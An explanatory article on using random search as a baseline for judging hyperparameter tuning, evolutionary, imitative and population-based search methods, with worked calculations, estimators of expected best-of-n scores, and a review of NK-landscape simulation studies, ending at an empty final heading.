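# Random-search baselines for testing population-based, imitative and evolutionary search in AI

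## Blind search and the methods compared with it

Random search draws candidates at random, scores each one and keeps the best. People who build AI systems use it to choose hyperparameters (settings fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate), network designs, prompts and whole programs. It also serves as a baseline. Because random search doesn't use earlier scores to choose new candidates, its results show how far luck and repeated tries can go alone. A more sophisticated method should do better than that before anyone credits its search strategy for the results.

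Suppose a system answers 60% of test questions correctly in its default form. A new search method tries 50 variants, and the best one answers 66% correctly. The method may not be the reason for the gain, because the best of 50 variants picked at random might also reach 66%. Fifty is a realistic number of variants. ADAS, a system for automated design, has a language model write "scaffolds", programs that organise a series of calls to another model to solve a problem. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) estimate in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that one ADAS run evaluates about 50 scaffolds and costs about $300. A control run, with 50 scaffolds written without any feedback, would roughly double the cost, which makes it tempting to skip.

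### Eight configurations and a landscape

A toy example with invented scores introduces the terms. A system that looks up documents before answering a question has three settings with two options each: whether it rewrites the question before searching, whether it splits the documents into long or short passages, and whether a second model reorders the passages it finds (reranking).

| Code | Rewriting | Long passages | Reranking | Score |
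|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | off | off | off | 50 |
| 100 | on | off | off | 55 |
| 010 | off | on | off | 46 |
| 001 | off | off | on | 48 |
| 110 | on | on | off | 52 |
| 101 | on | off | on | 51 |
| 011 | off | on | on | 58 |
| 111 | on | on | on | 66 |

Each row is a configuration, one complete candidate that a search can try. The eight rows make up the search space. Scoring one configuration once is an evaluation, and the budget is the total a search may use, measured in evaluations, computing power, money or hours. Eight rows don't require a search method, but every extra switch doubles the number of rows, and thirty switches make more than a billion.

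Two configurations are neighbours if a single small change turns one into the other. For strings of bits, that change is usually flipping exactly one bit, so 000 has the neighbours 100, 010 and 001 (Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel, 2025, *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes*). A search space, a score for each configuration and a rule for neighbours together make a fitness landscape. Sewall Wright introduced this picture in evolutionary biology in 1932, with reproductive success as the height of the ground.

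The highest-scoring configuration in the table is 111. But 100 is also a local maximum, meaning that it scores higher than all its neighbours. It scores 55, and its three neighbours score 50, 52 and 51. Ruggedness is how abruptly scores change from one neighbour to the next, and rugged landscapes tend to have many local maxima. This table has more than one because the settings interact. Reranking lowers the score by two points when the other two settings are off (50 to 48) and raises it by fourteen when both are on (52 to 66). If each setting added or removed a fixed number of points regardless of the others, the table would have one local maximum and any uphill path would lead to it.

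Local maxima also depend on which configurations count as neighbours. If a search may change two settings at once, 100 and 111 become neighbours and 100 is no longer a peak. *Revealing Domain-Spatiality Patterns for Configuration Tuning* (Ye, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which maps the landscapes of ordinary software, therefore treats the choice of distance between configurations as a crucial step.

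### How each method picks its next candidate

Blind search chooses which candidates to try without using any scores, then picks the one with the highest score at the end. It needs only a proposal distribution, which sets the probability of drawing each candidate. For example, it can draw from the eight rows above with equal probability or, when the candidates are programs, sample them by giving a language model the same prompt repeatedly. Grid search is also blind because it works through a fixed list of combinations, whatever the results.

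Hill climbing, or local search, keeps one current configuration and looks for better ones among its neighbours. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of about a thousand papers on the automated design of neural networks, describes the simplest form, which evaluates every neighbour of the best configuration so far and repeats from the new best. Starting at 000, it moves to 100, finds no better neighbour and stops at 55 after six evaluations. Six blind draws, with repeats allowed, would have found something better than 55 about 82% of the time. The start was unlucky, though, since the same procedure reaches 111 from six of the eight rows.

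In evolutionary search, a population of candidates competes. Reia, Aquino and Fontanari (2019), in *The surprising little effectiveness of cooperative algorithms in parallel problem solving*, use a standard version on strings of bits. It picks each parent at random, with probability proportional to its score, then copies the parent and flips each bit of the copy with a small probability. A sexual variant picks two parents and joins the front of one string to the back of the other. The method uses every current score, but only to weight the random choice of parents, and the weighting can be weak. For example, if the strings 011, 100, 000 and 010 score 58, 55, 50 and 46, the best has a 28% chance of being picked as the parent, compared with 25% if all four were equally likely.

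Imitative search does not use the lottery. In the version Reia and colleagues test, the best string in the population becomes the model. Each update picks a string at random, copies into it one of the model's bits that differs from its own, and then applies the same mutation. The method therefore uses the scores only to identify the best string. It does not check whether a copy raised the score. For example, a searcher at 100 with 111 as its model copies one of two bits, which lowers its score from 55 to 52 or 51, and only another copy raises it to 66.

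Population-based training applies a related idea to neural networks while they train. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, train a group of networks in parallel, starting with random hyperparameters, and compare them at intervals. Under one of their rules, a network in the bottom 20% copies the partly trained weights and the hyperparameters of a network in the top 20%, and then in one variant multiplies each hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8. The method finds a schedule of hyperparameters that changes during training, instead of one fixed set for the whole run.

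### A zero point

Blind search is the natural baseline for these methods because it is what remains when their feedback is removed. In Reia and colleagues' study, a mutation probability of one half makes every bit of a copy equally likely to be 0 or 1, regardless of the parent or the model being imitated, so evolution and imitation both become blind search. *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same logic to a system that evolves test problems on which one optimiser beats another. Its random baseline removes the evolution but keeps the evaluation function and the number of evaluations, so the difference in results is due to the feedback.

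However, everything else has to be equal, including the search space. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends two separate controls: random sampling, which draws one configuration and returns it, and random search, which draws many and returns the best. If, in the opening case, a single random variant averages 58% and the best of 50 random variants averages 65%, then the extra tries account for seven points and the method's feedback accounts for the one point between 65% and 66%. If a single random draw had already scored 64%, most of the credit would belong to whoever designed the search space.

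Blind search also suits a zero point because ruggedness does not affect it. Shuffling the eight scores in the table among the eight rows completely changes the prospects of hill climbing, but a random draw still has a one in eight chance of hitting the 66. Ye and colleagues compared the two methods on two real programs, the graphics toolkit Batik and the database H2. Hill climbing beat random search on Batik but lost to it on H2, whose landscape is more rugged.

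Methods that use feedback can therefore do worse than random search, and some do. *RAISE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 search methods on the same search space for document-lookup systems, with 30 evaluations on each of seven data sets and three runs per setting. Random search had the fourth-best average rank, 5.6, ahead of simulated annealing, both bandit methods and all three methods borrowed from reinforcement learning. Regularized evolution did slightly better, at 4.9. Results varied widely between data sets. Greedy search, a form of hill climbing, scored 0.417 against random search's 0.353 on one data set, but 0.199 against 0.232 on another. With so few evaluations and runs, the middle of the ranking could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

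### A low bar

Beating random search proves little, because very simple methods that use feedback often do it too. *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports that a local search with no parameters to tune beat random search consistently and by a wide margin, and recommends it as a baseline for that reason. An elaborate evolutionary method that beats random search may be doing no more than simple hill climbing.

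Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tuned 14 hyperparameters of a small language model, giving each method three 24-hour runs on one graphics processor. They measured prediction error in bits per byte, where lower is better, and the default settings scored about 0.991. Random search reached 0.9873, and TPE, a standard optimiser that models where good and bad scores lie, reached 0.9768. LLAMBO, which replaces the optimiser's statistical model with a language model, reached 0.9862 in the version closest to its original description. Its average was 0.0011 better than random search, a difference smaller than the spread between runs, but 0.0094 worse than TPE. A comparison with random search alone would have shown the small improvement and missed the larger gap. Another version of LLAMBO and a language-model agent that proposed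 settings directly both did worse than random search.

The strength of a random-search baseline also depends on the search space. Where experts have already filled the space with strong candidates, random search does well and is hard to beat. According to *Neural Architecture Search*, random search does poorly in large spaces, and a wide margin over it there may be due more to the space than to the method.

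### History: random search against the grid

Random search became a baseline by outperforming grid search, which also ignores the results of earlier trials. Until the early 2010s, most researchers tuned neural networks by hand, by grid search, or with both. A grid search takes a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination, so four values for each of five hyperparameters require 1,024 trials. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) compared grids with random draws from roughly the same region. On eight image-classification tasks with seven hyperparameters to set, 8 random trials matched or beat grids that averaged 100 trials.

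Random search can outperform grid search because only a few hyperparameters matter for any one task. Suppose there are two hyperparameters, only one has any effect, and the budget is nine trials. A three-by-three grid tests three values of the one that matters, three times each, while nine random trials test nine different values. Bergstra and Bengio estimated that between one and four of the seven hyperparameters mattered, depending on the task. The learning rate always did, but which others mattered varied by task, so nobody could have designed the right small grid in advance.

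This argument explains why random search beats grids, but it does not carry over to methods that use feedback, because they can learn which settings matter. The 2012 paper includes evidence on this point. On a larger model with up to 32 hyperparameters, Bergstra and Bengio compared 128 random trials with an earlier search in which experts had adjusted their choices as results came in, using 41 trials on average. Random search won on one task, tied on four and lost on three. Bergstra and Bengio proposed it as the "natural baseline" for adaptive methods, which they expected to win sometimes, and the experts' results suggest they were right.

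Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, complained that papers on automated network design still lacked adequate comparisons with random search. Their random search, which stopped weak candidates early, reached 2.85% error on a standard image benchmark, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, then a leading specialised method. DARTS, another specialised method, had a lower error than their random search, but by a much smaller margin than the published random baselines had implied.

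### What a fair comparison has to settle

Anyone who sets up such a comparison has to make these decisions:

1. Which search space and proposal distribution will both sides share, including, as Gideoni and colleagues recommend, the same language model and the same background knowledge?
2. Which baselines will stand beside blind search, given that a default configuration, a single random draw and a hill climber each answer a different question?
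3. What unit will the budget use, when in the 24 hours that Ferreira and colleagues allowed, random search got through 568 trials, over half of them crashes, and TPE got through 317?
4. What score would blind search be expected to reach with that budget?
5. How many fresh evaluations will the winner get, since the highest of 50 noisy scores is partly the luckiest?
6. How many times will each whole search run, so that the gap between methods can be set against the gap between runs?
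7. How rugged is the task, and is it close enough to the tasks behind an earlier result for that result to apply?

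## Calculating what blind search would achieve

Much of what blind search would achieve can be calculated by hand, because blind draws are independent and the chance of any outcome in n draws follows from its chance in one draw. In the running example, the system's search method tried 50 variants and reached 66%, while a single random variant averages 58% and the best of 50 random variants averages 65%.

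### The chance of a good draw

Rank all configurations by score and take the top 5%. One random draw misses this group with probability 0.95, two draws both miss it with probability 0.95 × 0.95, and n draws all miss it with probability 0.95^n. For a top fraction q, the chance that at least one of n draws lands in it is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

With 59 random draws, the chance of finding at least one top-5% configuration is 1 − 0.95^59, or 95.2%. With 58 draws it is 94.9%. Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2015), in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*, call this the "rule of 59" and remark that it is known in the field but hard to find in the literature. For a 95% chance of finding a configuration in the top fraction q, the number of draws needed is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q), rounded up, or roughly 3/q when q is small. A top-1% configuration takes 299 draws.

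The formula does not depend on the number of hyperparameters or the size of the search space, and it assumes nothing about how scores vary. However, the "top 5%" means the top 5% of what the sampler produces, which may not be any good. Suppose only learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001 work, and the sampler covers the range from 0.00001 to 0.1. A uniform draw lands in the good region 0.9% of the time, so it takes 332 draws to have a 95% chance of landing there at least once. A log-uniform draw, which gives each factor of ten the same probability, lands there 25% of the time and needs 11 draws.

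The number of hyperparameters matters again when "good" means a fixed region of the space. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), which traces the argument to a 1958 paper by Brooks, uses an example in which the good region's share of the space halves with each hyperparameter that matters. With three such hyperparameters, the good region is one eighth of the space and random search needs 23 draws. The same formula gives 382 draws for seven hyperparameters and 3,067 for ten.

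In practice, q has to be measured. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, ran random search on language models of several sizes and measured the share of configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable prediction error. The share was 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters and 28.1% for models with 134 million. With these values of q, the formula gives 37 draws for the small models and 10 for the large ones. Blind search was a much stronger baseline on the larger models, with the same sampler for the training settings.

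### The average best of n draws

Configurations can be ranked on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A random draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, and n draws divide it into n + 1 gaps. By symmetry, each gap has an average length of 1/(n + 1). The best draw is one gap below the top, so its average rank is n/(n + 1). For 50 draws, that is 50/51, so the best draw beats about 98% of all configurations on average.

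Turning ranks into scores requires an assumption about how scores are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the chance that one draw falls below z standard deviations above the mean is Φ(z), the value given in a standard normal table, and the chance that all n draws do is Φ(z)^n. For example, 97.7% of draws fall below two standard deviations above the mean, but the chance that 50 draws all do is only 32%. The expected best score has no simple formula for general n, but a computer can calculate it quickly.

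| Draws | Chance of a top-5% draw | Chance of a top-1% draw | Average rank of the best | Average best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% | 90.9% | 1.54 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 39.5% | 98.0% | 2.25 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63.4% | 99.0% | 2.51 |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 3.04 |

In the running example, the best of 50 variants scores seven points above the average, or 2.25 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 3.1 points. Doubling the draws to 100 would raise the expected best score from 65% to 65.8%, and 500 draws would raise it to about 67.5%. Some of the spread between variants may be measurement noise, which inflates the best variant's score without making the variant any better.

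The normal distribution is a simplifying assumption that affects the last column but not the two middle columns or the ranks. Real scores have a ceiling and often a long tail of failures, like the crashed trials in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison.

### Finding the single best configuration

In some experiments, the search must find the single best configuration. Suppose there are S = 4,096 configurations (the number of 12-bit strings) and exactly one is best. Each blind draw finds it with probability p = 1/4,096. Let E be the average number of draws needed. The search always makes a first draw, and with probability 1 − p that draw fails and an average of E more are needed, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p = 4,096.

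The number of draws varies widely around the average. Half of all searches finish within 2,839 draws, 37% need more than 4,096, and a 95% chance of success requires about 12,270.

These figures assume sampling with replacement, where the search may draw the same configuration twice. A search that lists what it has tried and never repeats a configuration samples without replacement. The best configuration is then equally likely to come up at any position, so finding it takes (S + 1)/2, or 2,048.5, draws on average, and 3,892 draws give a 95% chance of finding it. Keeping the list roughly halves the average number of draws, and the search is still blind because the list doesn't record scores.

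Whether draws can repeat matters only when the budget is a sizeable fraction of the space. In the eight-row table of document-lookup settings, six draws with repeats allowed had an 82% chance of beating 55. Without repeats, only one of the 28 possible selections of six rows misses both of the rows above 55, so the chance rises to 96%. With 50 draws from a billion configurations, repeats almost never happen and the two calculations give almost the same result.

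### Several searchers at once

Population-based methods move many searchers in parallel, so their baseline must too. The usual test bed is the NK landscape, an artificial fitness landscape on strings of N bits in which each bit's contribution to the score depends on K others. Researchers count the updates made by all searchers until one finds the best string. Dividing this count by the number of possible strings gives the rescaled cost C, which makes landscapes of different sizes comparable.

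For blind search, C follows from the same reasoning as before. All M searchers miss in one round with probability (1 − p)^M, so a round succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M and the search lasts 1/[1 − (1 − p)^M] rounds on average. Each round costs M updates. Multiplying by M and dividing by S, which is the same as multiplying by p, gives the expression that Reia and colleagues use as their baseline:

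C = Mp / [1 − (1 − p)^M]

| Searchers M | Average rounds | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 41.5 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1.13 |
| 4,096 | 1.6 | 1.58 |
| 40,960 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

C exceeds 1 because a round cannot stop halfway. When one of 100 searchers finds the best string, the others still use their updates, which wastes about half a round on average, or 50 updates, and adds 1% to the 4,096 that a single searcher needs. Once the group is as large as the space, most searches end in the first round or two and any additional searcher is almost entirely wasted, so C grows in proportion to M. A cooperative method with 4,096 searchers and a C of 1.3 would therefore beat its blind baseline, although it needs more updates than a single blind searcher.

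C counts updates rather than computing time. Reia and colleagues point out that this puts blind search at a disadvantage, since its update is the simplest and fastest.

Blind search can also be a random walk. In *Exploring NK Fitness Landscapes Using Imitative Learning* (Fontanari, 2015), each searcher flips one randomly chosen bit of its string per round, regardless of the scores. For 12 bits, this walk has a C of about 1.12, so a single searcher needs some 4,570 updates, compared with 4,096 for fresh random draws. The walk is slower because it revisits strings. Each flip has a one in twelve chance of undoing the previous one, and longer loops waste a little more. The difference shrinks as strings get longer, but at 12 bits it can change whether a method appears to beat blind search, since a method with a C of 1.05 would beat the walk but lose to fresh random draws.

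### Turning a result into a number of random draws

A method's lead over random search is easier to interpret as the number of random draws needed to match the method's score than as a difference in points. A one-point gain may be trivial on one task and very hard to achieve on another.

The quick calculation uses the method's quantile, the share of random configurations that score below its result. The average number of random draws needed to match the result is about 1/(1 − quantile), so a result that beats 99% of configurations is equivalent to about 100 draws. In the running example, 66% is 2.57 standard deviations above the mean. Under the normal assumption, only 0.51% of random variants score that high, so the result is equivalent to about 197 draws.

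A second way to convert is to find the number of draws whose best score averages 66%, which is only about 120. The two numbers differ because an occasional set of draws contains something far better than 66%, which raises the average. The best of 120 draws therefore averages 66% even though it reaches 66% in slightly fewer than half of all searches. The second conversion is the fair comparison when the method's own figure is an average over several runs. The method used 50 evaluations, so its feedback had the same effect as giving random search about 2.4 times as many evaluations. Reporting that ratio is more informative than reporting that the method was "one point better".

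Nishihara and colleagues also compare search strategies by the ratio of budgets at which their average best results match. They show why with a strategy that wastes its first draw and then plays perfectly, which should look almost perfect after a thousand draws. If each later draw has a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the strategy's average lowest loss is always exactly twice that of the perfect one, because each draw halves the average and the strategy is one draw behind. If losses are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ratio of average lowest losses approaches 1. The ratio of budgets is (T + 1)/T after T draws in both cases, and rescaling or shifting the losses doesn't change it.

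### Drawing the curve from a pool of evaluations

These calculations require the distribution of random scores, which is usually unknown in advance for a real task. *Automated Algorithm Design for Auto-Tuning Optimizers* (2025) is one exception. It deals with search spaces whose best value is already known, and it rates optimisers over time against a calculated baseline, typically random search. Otherwise, researchers have to estimate the distribution by running random configurations. One pool of runs is enough to plot the expected best score against the number of draws, which is called a best-of-n curve.

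*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard way to calculate the expected best of n random picks, with replacement, from a pool of B scores. If the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, one pick is no better than the i-th score with probability i/B, and all n picks are no better with probability (i/B)^n. The best pick is therefore the i-th score with probability (i/B)^n − ((i − 1)/B)^n. The expected best is the sum of the scores weighted by these probabilities. Repeatedly drawing n scores and averaging the highest from each draw would converge to the same number, but the formula has no resampling error.

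For a pool of five scores (50, 52, 55, 58 and 66) and n = 2, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the expected best score is 59.2.

Dodge and colleagues used such curves to show that the winner of a comparison can depend on the budget. In rating the sentiment of film reviews, logistic regression had the higher expected score for fewer than 10 random trials, and a neural network had it for larger budgets. They also calculated the equivalent number of random draws for published results. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, the expected best score matched the one its developers had reported after 55 random trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor. The developers had not disclosed how much tuning they did, which was normal at the time. Of 50 papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled from a 2018 conference, 10% gave the number of trials.

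A year later, *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) identified a flaw in the recipe. Picking with replacement often picks the same score twice, and a repeated score cannot raise the best. The estimate is therefore too low on average for every n above 1. The paper's correction averages the best score over all sets of n different scores. In the pool of five, the average best of the ten possible pairs is 60.0, compared with 59.2 under the original recipe. At n = 5, the corrected estimate is 66 and the original is 63.1.

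Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted that the original estimator is biased but defended it because the corrected one varies more from pool to pool. They took 100 real trials each of a stronger and a weaker model, drew small pools of 15 to 30 from them, and found that the corrected estimator ranked the weaker model higher more often than the original did. But they tested the corrected estimator in its weakest setting, with n equal to the size of the pool, in which it just returns the highest score in the pool.

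The direction of the error matters more for a blind baseline than in a comparison of two models, because underestimating random search makes the method compared with it look better. In the running example, with a pool of 50 random variants and the curve read at n = 50, the original estimator would put blind search at about 64.4% on average instead of 65%, so the method's one-point advantage would look like 1.6 points. The corrected estimator would be right on average, but the best score in a single pool of 50 typically differs from its expected value by about 1.4 points, which is more than the method's advantage. A pool several times larger than n avoids these problems, and the two estimators then agree closely.

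### How large the pool has to be

A curve from a small pool can be unreliable without looking so. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) compared two text classifiers on two samples of 25 random trials each. The more complex model overtook the simpler one in only one sample, after 13 or 20 trials depending on the estimator. Resampling the pool to get error bars, the usual remedy, doesn't work. Tang and colleagues found that, with a pool of 50, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by n = 20. Resampling can't produce scores higher than any in the pool, and the best of n depends on those scores.

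Lourie, Cho and He instead bound the whole score distribution and use those bounds to bound the curve, which gives bands with exactly the stated reliability. They plot the median best score rather than the mean, since a searcher has an even chance of doing better or worse than the median. In their tests on one language-understanding task, bounding the curve up to n draws at 80% confidence took about 6.25 × n evaluations, or about 313 for a best-of-50 baseline.

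Few projects can run a control with six times the method's own budget. An alternative that needs fewer runs is to assume something about the shape of the distribution near the top. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained 1,024 random configurations in each of three settings: a small language model, a fine-tuned text classifier and an image classifier. Close to the best configuration, the error rose like the sides of a bowl, with random noise added. This region contained between 34% and 57% of the draws, so even a short random search reached it. With only 48 draws, confidence bands that used the bowl shape extended past 48 draws, whereas bands without it became useless after 8. However, somebody has to judge by eye where the bowl begins, and the experiments support the assumption only for hyperparameters, not for prompts or programs.

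The bowl also predicts how fast blind search improves. In a bowl with γ dimensions that matter, the share of configurations within a gap d of the lowest error grows as d^(γ/2). The best of n draws falls in roughly the top 1/n of configurations, so its gap shrinks as n^(−2/γ). Halving the gap takes four times as many draws when four dimensions matter and twice as many when two do. When only one matters, doubling the draws cuts the gap to a quarter. In the 2026 experiments on language models of different sizes, γ fell towards one as the models grew.

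## Imitation and evolution against blind search on NK landscapes

Since 2015, physicists at the University of São Paulo have run simulations comparing imitation, and later evolution, with blind search on NK landscapes. NK landscapes suit the comparison because the experimenters know which string is best and can control how rugged the landscape is by changing one number. On smooth landscapes, the imitating searchers needed as little as a fiftieth of the updates that blind search needed. On rugged ones, they sometimes did many times worse than blind search.

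### A landscape by hand

In the most common version of the NK landscape, each bit's contribution to the score depends on its own value and the values of the K bits to its right, wrapping round at the end of the string. Each bit has a table that holds a random number between 0 and 1 for every combination of those values. A string's score is the average of the matching table entries, one for each bit.

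With N = 3 and K = 1, each bit has one partner, so its table has four entries. In the tables below, the bit's own value comes first in each pair.

| Pair | Bit 1 (partner: bit 2) | Bit 2 (partner: bit 3) | Bit 3 (partner: bit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In the string 110, bit 1 and its partner read 11, which gives 0.9. Bit 2 and its partner read 10, which gives 0.4. Bit 3 is 0 and its partner is 1, which gives 0.3. The average is 0.53. The same procedure gives all eight scores:

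| String | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.77 |

This landscape has two maxima. The best string is 111, and 000 is a local maximum at the opposite corner, three flips away.

### From smooth to random

Flipping bit 1 of 000 changes the contributions of bit 1 and of bit 3, whose partner is bit 1. The contribution of bit 2 stays at 0.7. In general, one flip replaces K + 1 of the N contributions with fresh random numbers and leaves the other N − K − 1 alone. Since all contributions vary equally and independently, the correlation between the scores of two neighbours is the share that they have in common:

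1 − (K + 1)/N

At K = 0 the bits do not interact, so there is a single maximum. At K = N − 1 flipping any bit replaces every contribution, so all 2^N scores are independent. A string is a maximum if it scores higher than all N of its neighbours, which happens with probability 1/(N + 1). The expected number of maxima is 2^N/(N + 1), or about 315 for 12 bits. In *Local Optima Networks*, Ochoa, Verel and colleagues (2014) counted the maxima of 30 random 18-bit landscapes at K = 17 and found 13,801 on average, against 13,797 from the formula.

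For values of K in between, *An analysis of NK and generalized NK landscapes* (Buzas and Dinitz, 2013) calculates the expected number of local maxima by multiplying 2^N by the probability that a random string scores higher than all its neighbours. If the scores follow a normal distribution, that probability is a standard integral that a computer can evaluate. For 12 bits and K = 9, this gives about 207 maxima.

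| K (N = 12) | Correlation between neighbours | Number of maxima |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11/12 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 5 in one landscape, 15 in another |
| 3 | 2/3 | 27 on average |
| 4 | 7/12 | 47, 50 and 53 in three landscapes |
| 9 | 1/6 | about 207 expected |
| 11 | 0 | about 315 expected |

Because the tables are random, two landscapes with the same N and K can differ a lot, as the row for K = 2 shows. A result from a single landscape may therefore depend partly on that landscape's particular tables.

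### When no search can beat blind sampling

On a landscape with K = N − 1, each string has its own set of random numbers, so the scores already computed carry no information about the remaining strings. Whether a search picks its next new string by copying the leader, by mutation, by climbing or by tossing coins, the score is a fresh draw from the same distribution. On average over landscapes, every search that never scores a string twice therefore does exactly as well as blind sampling without replacement. With 12 bits, that average is the 2,048.5 evaluations calculated earlier, a rescaled cost C of 0.5.

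This is a special case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give a more general condition under which the result holds, namely that every way of assigning a given set of scores to the configurations is equally likely. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), the original theorem means that, over all possible problems, a method loses to random search by as much in total as it wins.

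Imitation and evolution sometimes score the same string twice. If each bit of a 12-bit copy flips with probability 0.1, the copy comes out unchanged 28% of the time (0.9^12), and scoring it again wastes an evaluation. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) points out that such revisiting breaks the theorem's conditions, but at K = N − 1 it can only hurt. No method can get its average C below 0.5 there, and any excess over 0.5 comes from repeats. Blind search with replacement has a C of 1 because it also repeats strings, so a method that beats it on such a landscape does so only by repeating fewer of them.

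Below K = N − 1, neighbours share contributions and tend to have similar scores, so a good score is a reason to look nearby. According to *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021), the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply when neighbours have similar scores. Igel and Toussaint show that it also does not apply when the number of local minima, or the steepest step between neighbours, is limited. Some method can then beat blind search, but experiments are needed to find out whether imitation or evolution does.

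### One update of an imitating searcher

In Fontanari's version of imitative search, at each update a searcher looks at the model, the best string in the group, and with probability p copies one bit that differs from its own. Otherwise it flips one randomly chosen bit. A searcher identical to the model always flips a random bit. At p = 0 the searchers ignore each other and the search is the blind random walk, with a C of about 1.12 for 12 bits.

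The three-bit landscape shows how imitation can go wrong. Suppose three searchers are at 000, 110 and 011, with scores of 0.60, 0.53 and 0.43. The other two copy the searcher at 000 because it has the highest score. The searcher at 110 is one flip away from the best string, 111. If it explores, it has a one in three chance of reaching 111. If it copies, it moves to 010 or 100, both of which score lower and are further from 111. The searcher at 011 is in the same position. With a copying probability of p = 0.8, each has a 7% chance of reaching 111 at its next update, compared with 33% if it always explored.

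The model can leave 000 because it always explores. If it flips to 010, which scores 0.40, the searcher at 110 has the best score and becomes the model, so it explores and may find 111. But if a fourth searcher is also at 000, it stays there as the model when the first one leaves. The first then differs from the model by one bit, so the next time it copies, it returns to 000. A group therefore has much more trouble leaving a local maximum when its leader has copies, and large groups and frequent copying both produce more copies.

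### Fifty times cheaper, or stuck

Fontanari ran 100,000 searches per setting on three 12-bit landscapes, one each for K = 0, 2 and 4. At K = 0, the best setting was a group of five that always copied (M = 5, p = 1). It needed about 92 updates, one-fiftieth as many as independent search. The K = 0 landscape has only one maximum, so a higher score reliably means a string closer to the best one, and copying the leader always helps. Larger groups did worse than five because a string has only 12 neighbours, and searchers crowded around the leader start to test the same ones.

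At K = 2, the highest of the four local maxima had 98% of the best string's score and was three flips away from it. In a typical run with ten searchers and p = 0.99, the group settled on that maximum, its members differing by less than one bit on average, and stayed there until it suddenly jumped to the best string. Groups of three escaped much more easily.

The landscape with K = 4 had 52 local maxima besides the best string. At p = 0.8, Fontanari could not find the best string with groups of more than 12, and puts their C above 50, which is more than 200,000 updates on a landscape of 4,096 strings. Small groups with the same p still beat independent search by a wide margin, so the harm came from the combination of group size and copying. Four other landscapes with K = 4 showed the same pattern at p = 0.5, although C varied greatly between landscapes once groups got stuck.

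Fontanari also reports that, for every fixed group size, a well-chosen p made imitation at least as good as independent search, which is guaranteed because p = 0 is independent search. The more informative result is that the best p fell as groups grew. The comparison omits the computation needed to find the best p, which a fair budget has to include.

In the later study *Predictability of the imitative learning trajectories*, Campos and Fontanari (2018) gave 50 searchers the hardest possible start, with every bit different from the best string. Some copying helped on their rugged landscapes with smaller K, but at K = 11 the best policy was never to copy (p = 0), which agrees with the no-free-lunch result. Surprisingly, heavy copying took more computation at K = 4, with 47 maxima, than at K = 11, with 292. Campos and Fontanari attribute this to the local maxima at K = 4 being further apart,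 which makes it harder to escape from one to another.

### Evolution on the same test

Reia and colleagues added two genetic algorithms, one asexual and one sexual, and used a broader set of landscapes, with 100 for each combination of N and K. They ran 1,000 searches on each landscape and averaged the computational costs. They also changed the imitation rule so that all three methods had the same source of variation. Each update now copies a bit from the model and then flips each bit with probability u. Blind search here draws new strings and has a C of about 1.

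On the smooth 12-bit landscapes, imitation with the best M and u took about a twentieth as much computation as blind search. The genetic algorithms only halved the computation, and with u = 0.001 the asexual one took at least twice as much as blind search at every population size. Blind search can also halve its computation by never repeating a string.

The weak point of the evolutionary search is that it chooses parents at random, with probability proportional to score. On a smooth 12-bit landscape, scores cluster around 0.5 and changing one bit moves the score by 0.028 on average. A parent that is better by one bit is therefore only about 6% more likely to be selected, and in a small population chance easily outweighs that advantage. Imitation avoids this problem because the other strings copy from the best one, however small its lead.

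On rugged landscapes, imitation loses this advantage. With N = 12, K = 9 and u = 0.1, blind search matched or beat all three methods at every population size. To address the objection that nobody expects such methods to find the single best string, Reia and colleagues also gave each search a fixed runtime and recorded the best score it reached. With 10 or 200 searchers, none of the three methods beat blind search on this score or on the share of runs that found the best string in time.

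The comparison fixed the mutation rate u at 0.1. At u = 0.5, each of the three would have reproduced blind search exactly, so none of them could have done worse than blind search if u had been tuned. The experiment shows that the feedback did not help at an ordinary mutation rate, but it does not show whether a rate between 0.1 and 0.5 would have done a little better than blind search.

### How cheap is the greedy climber?

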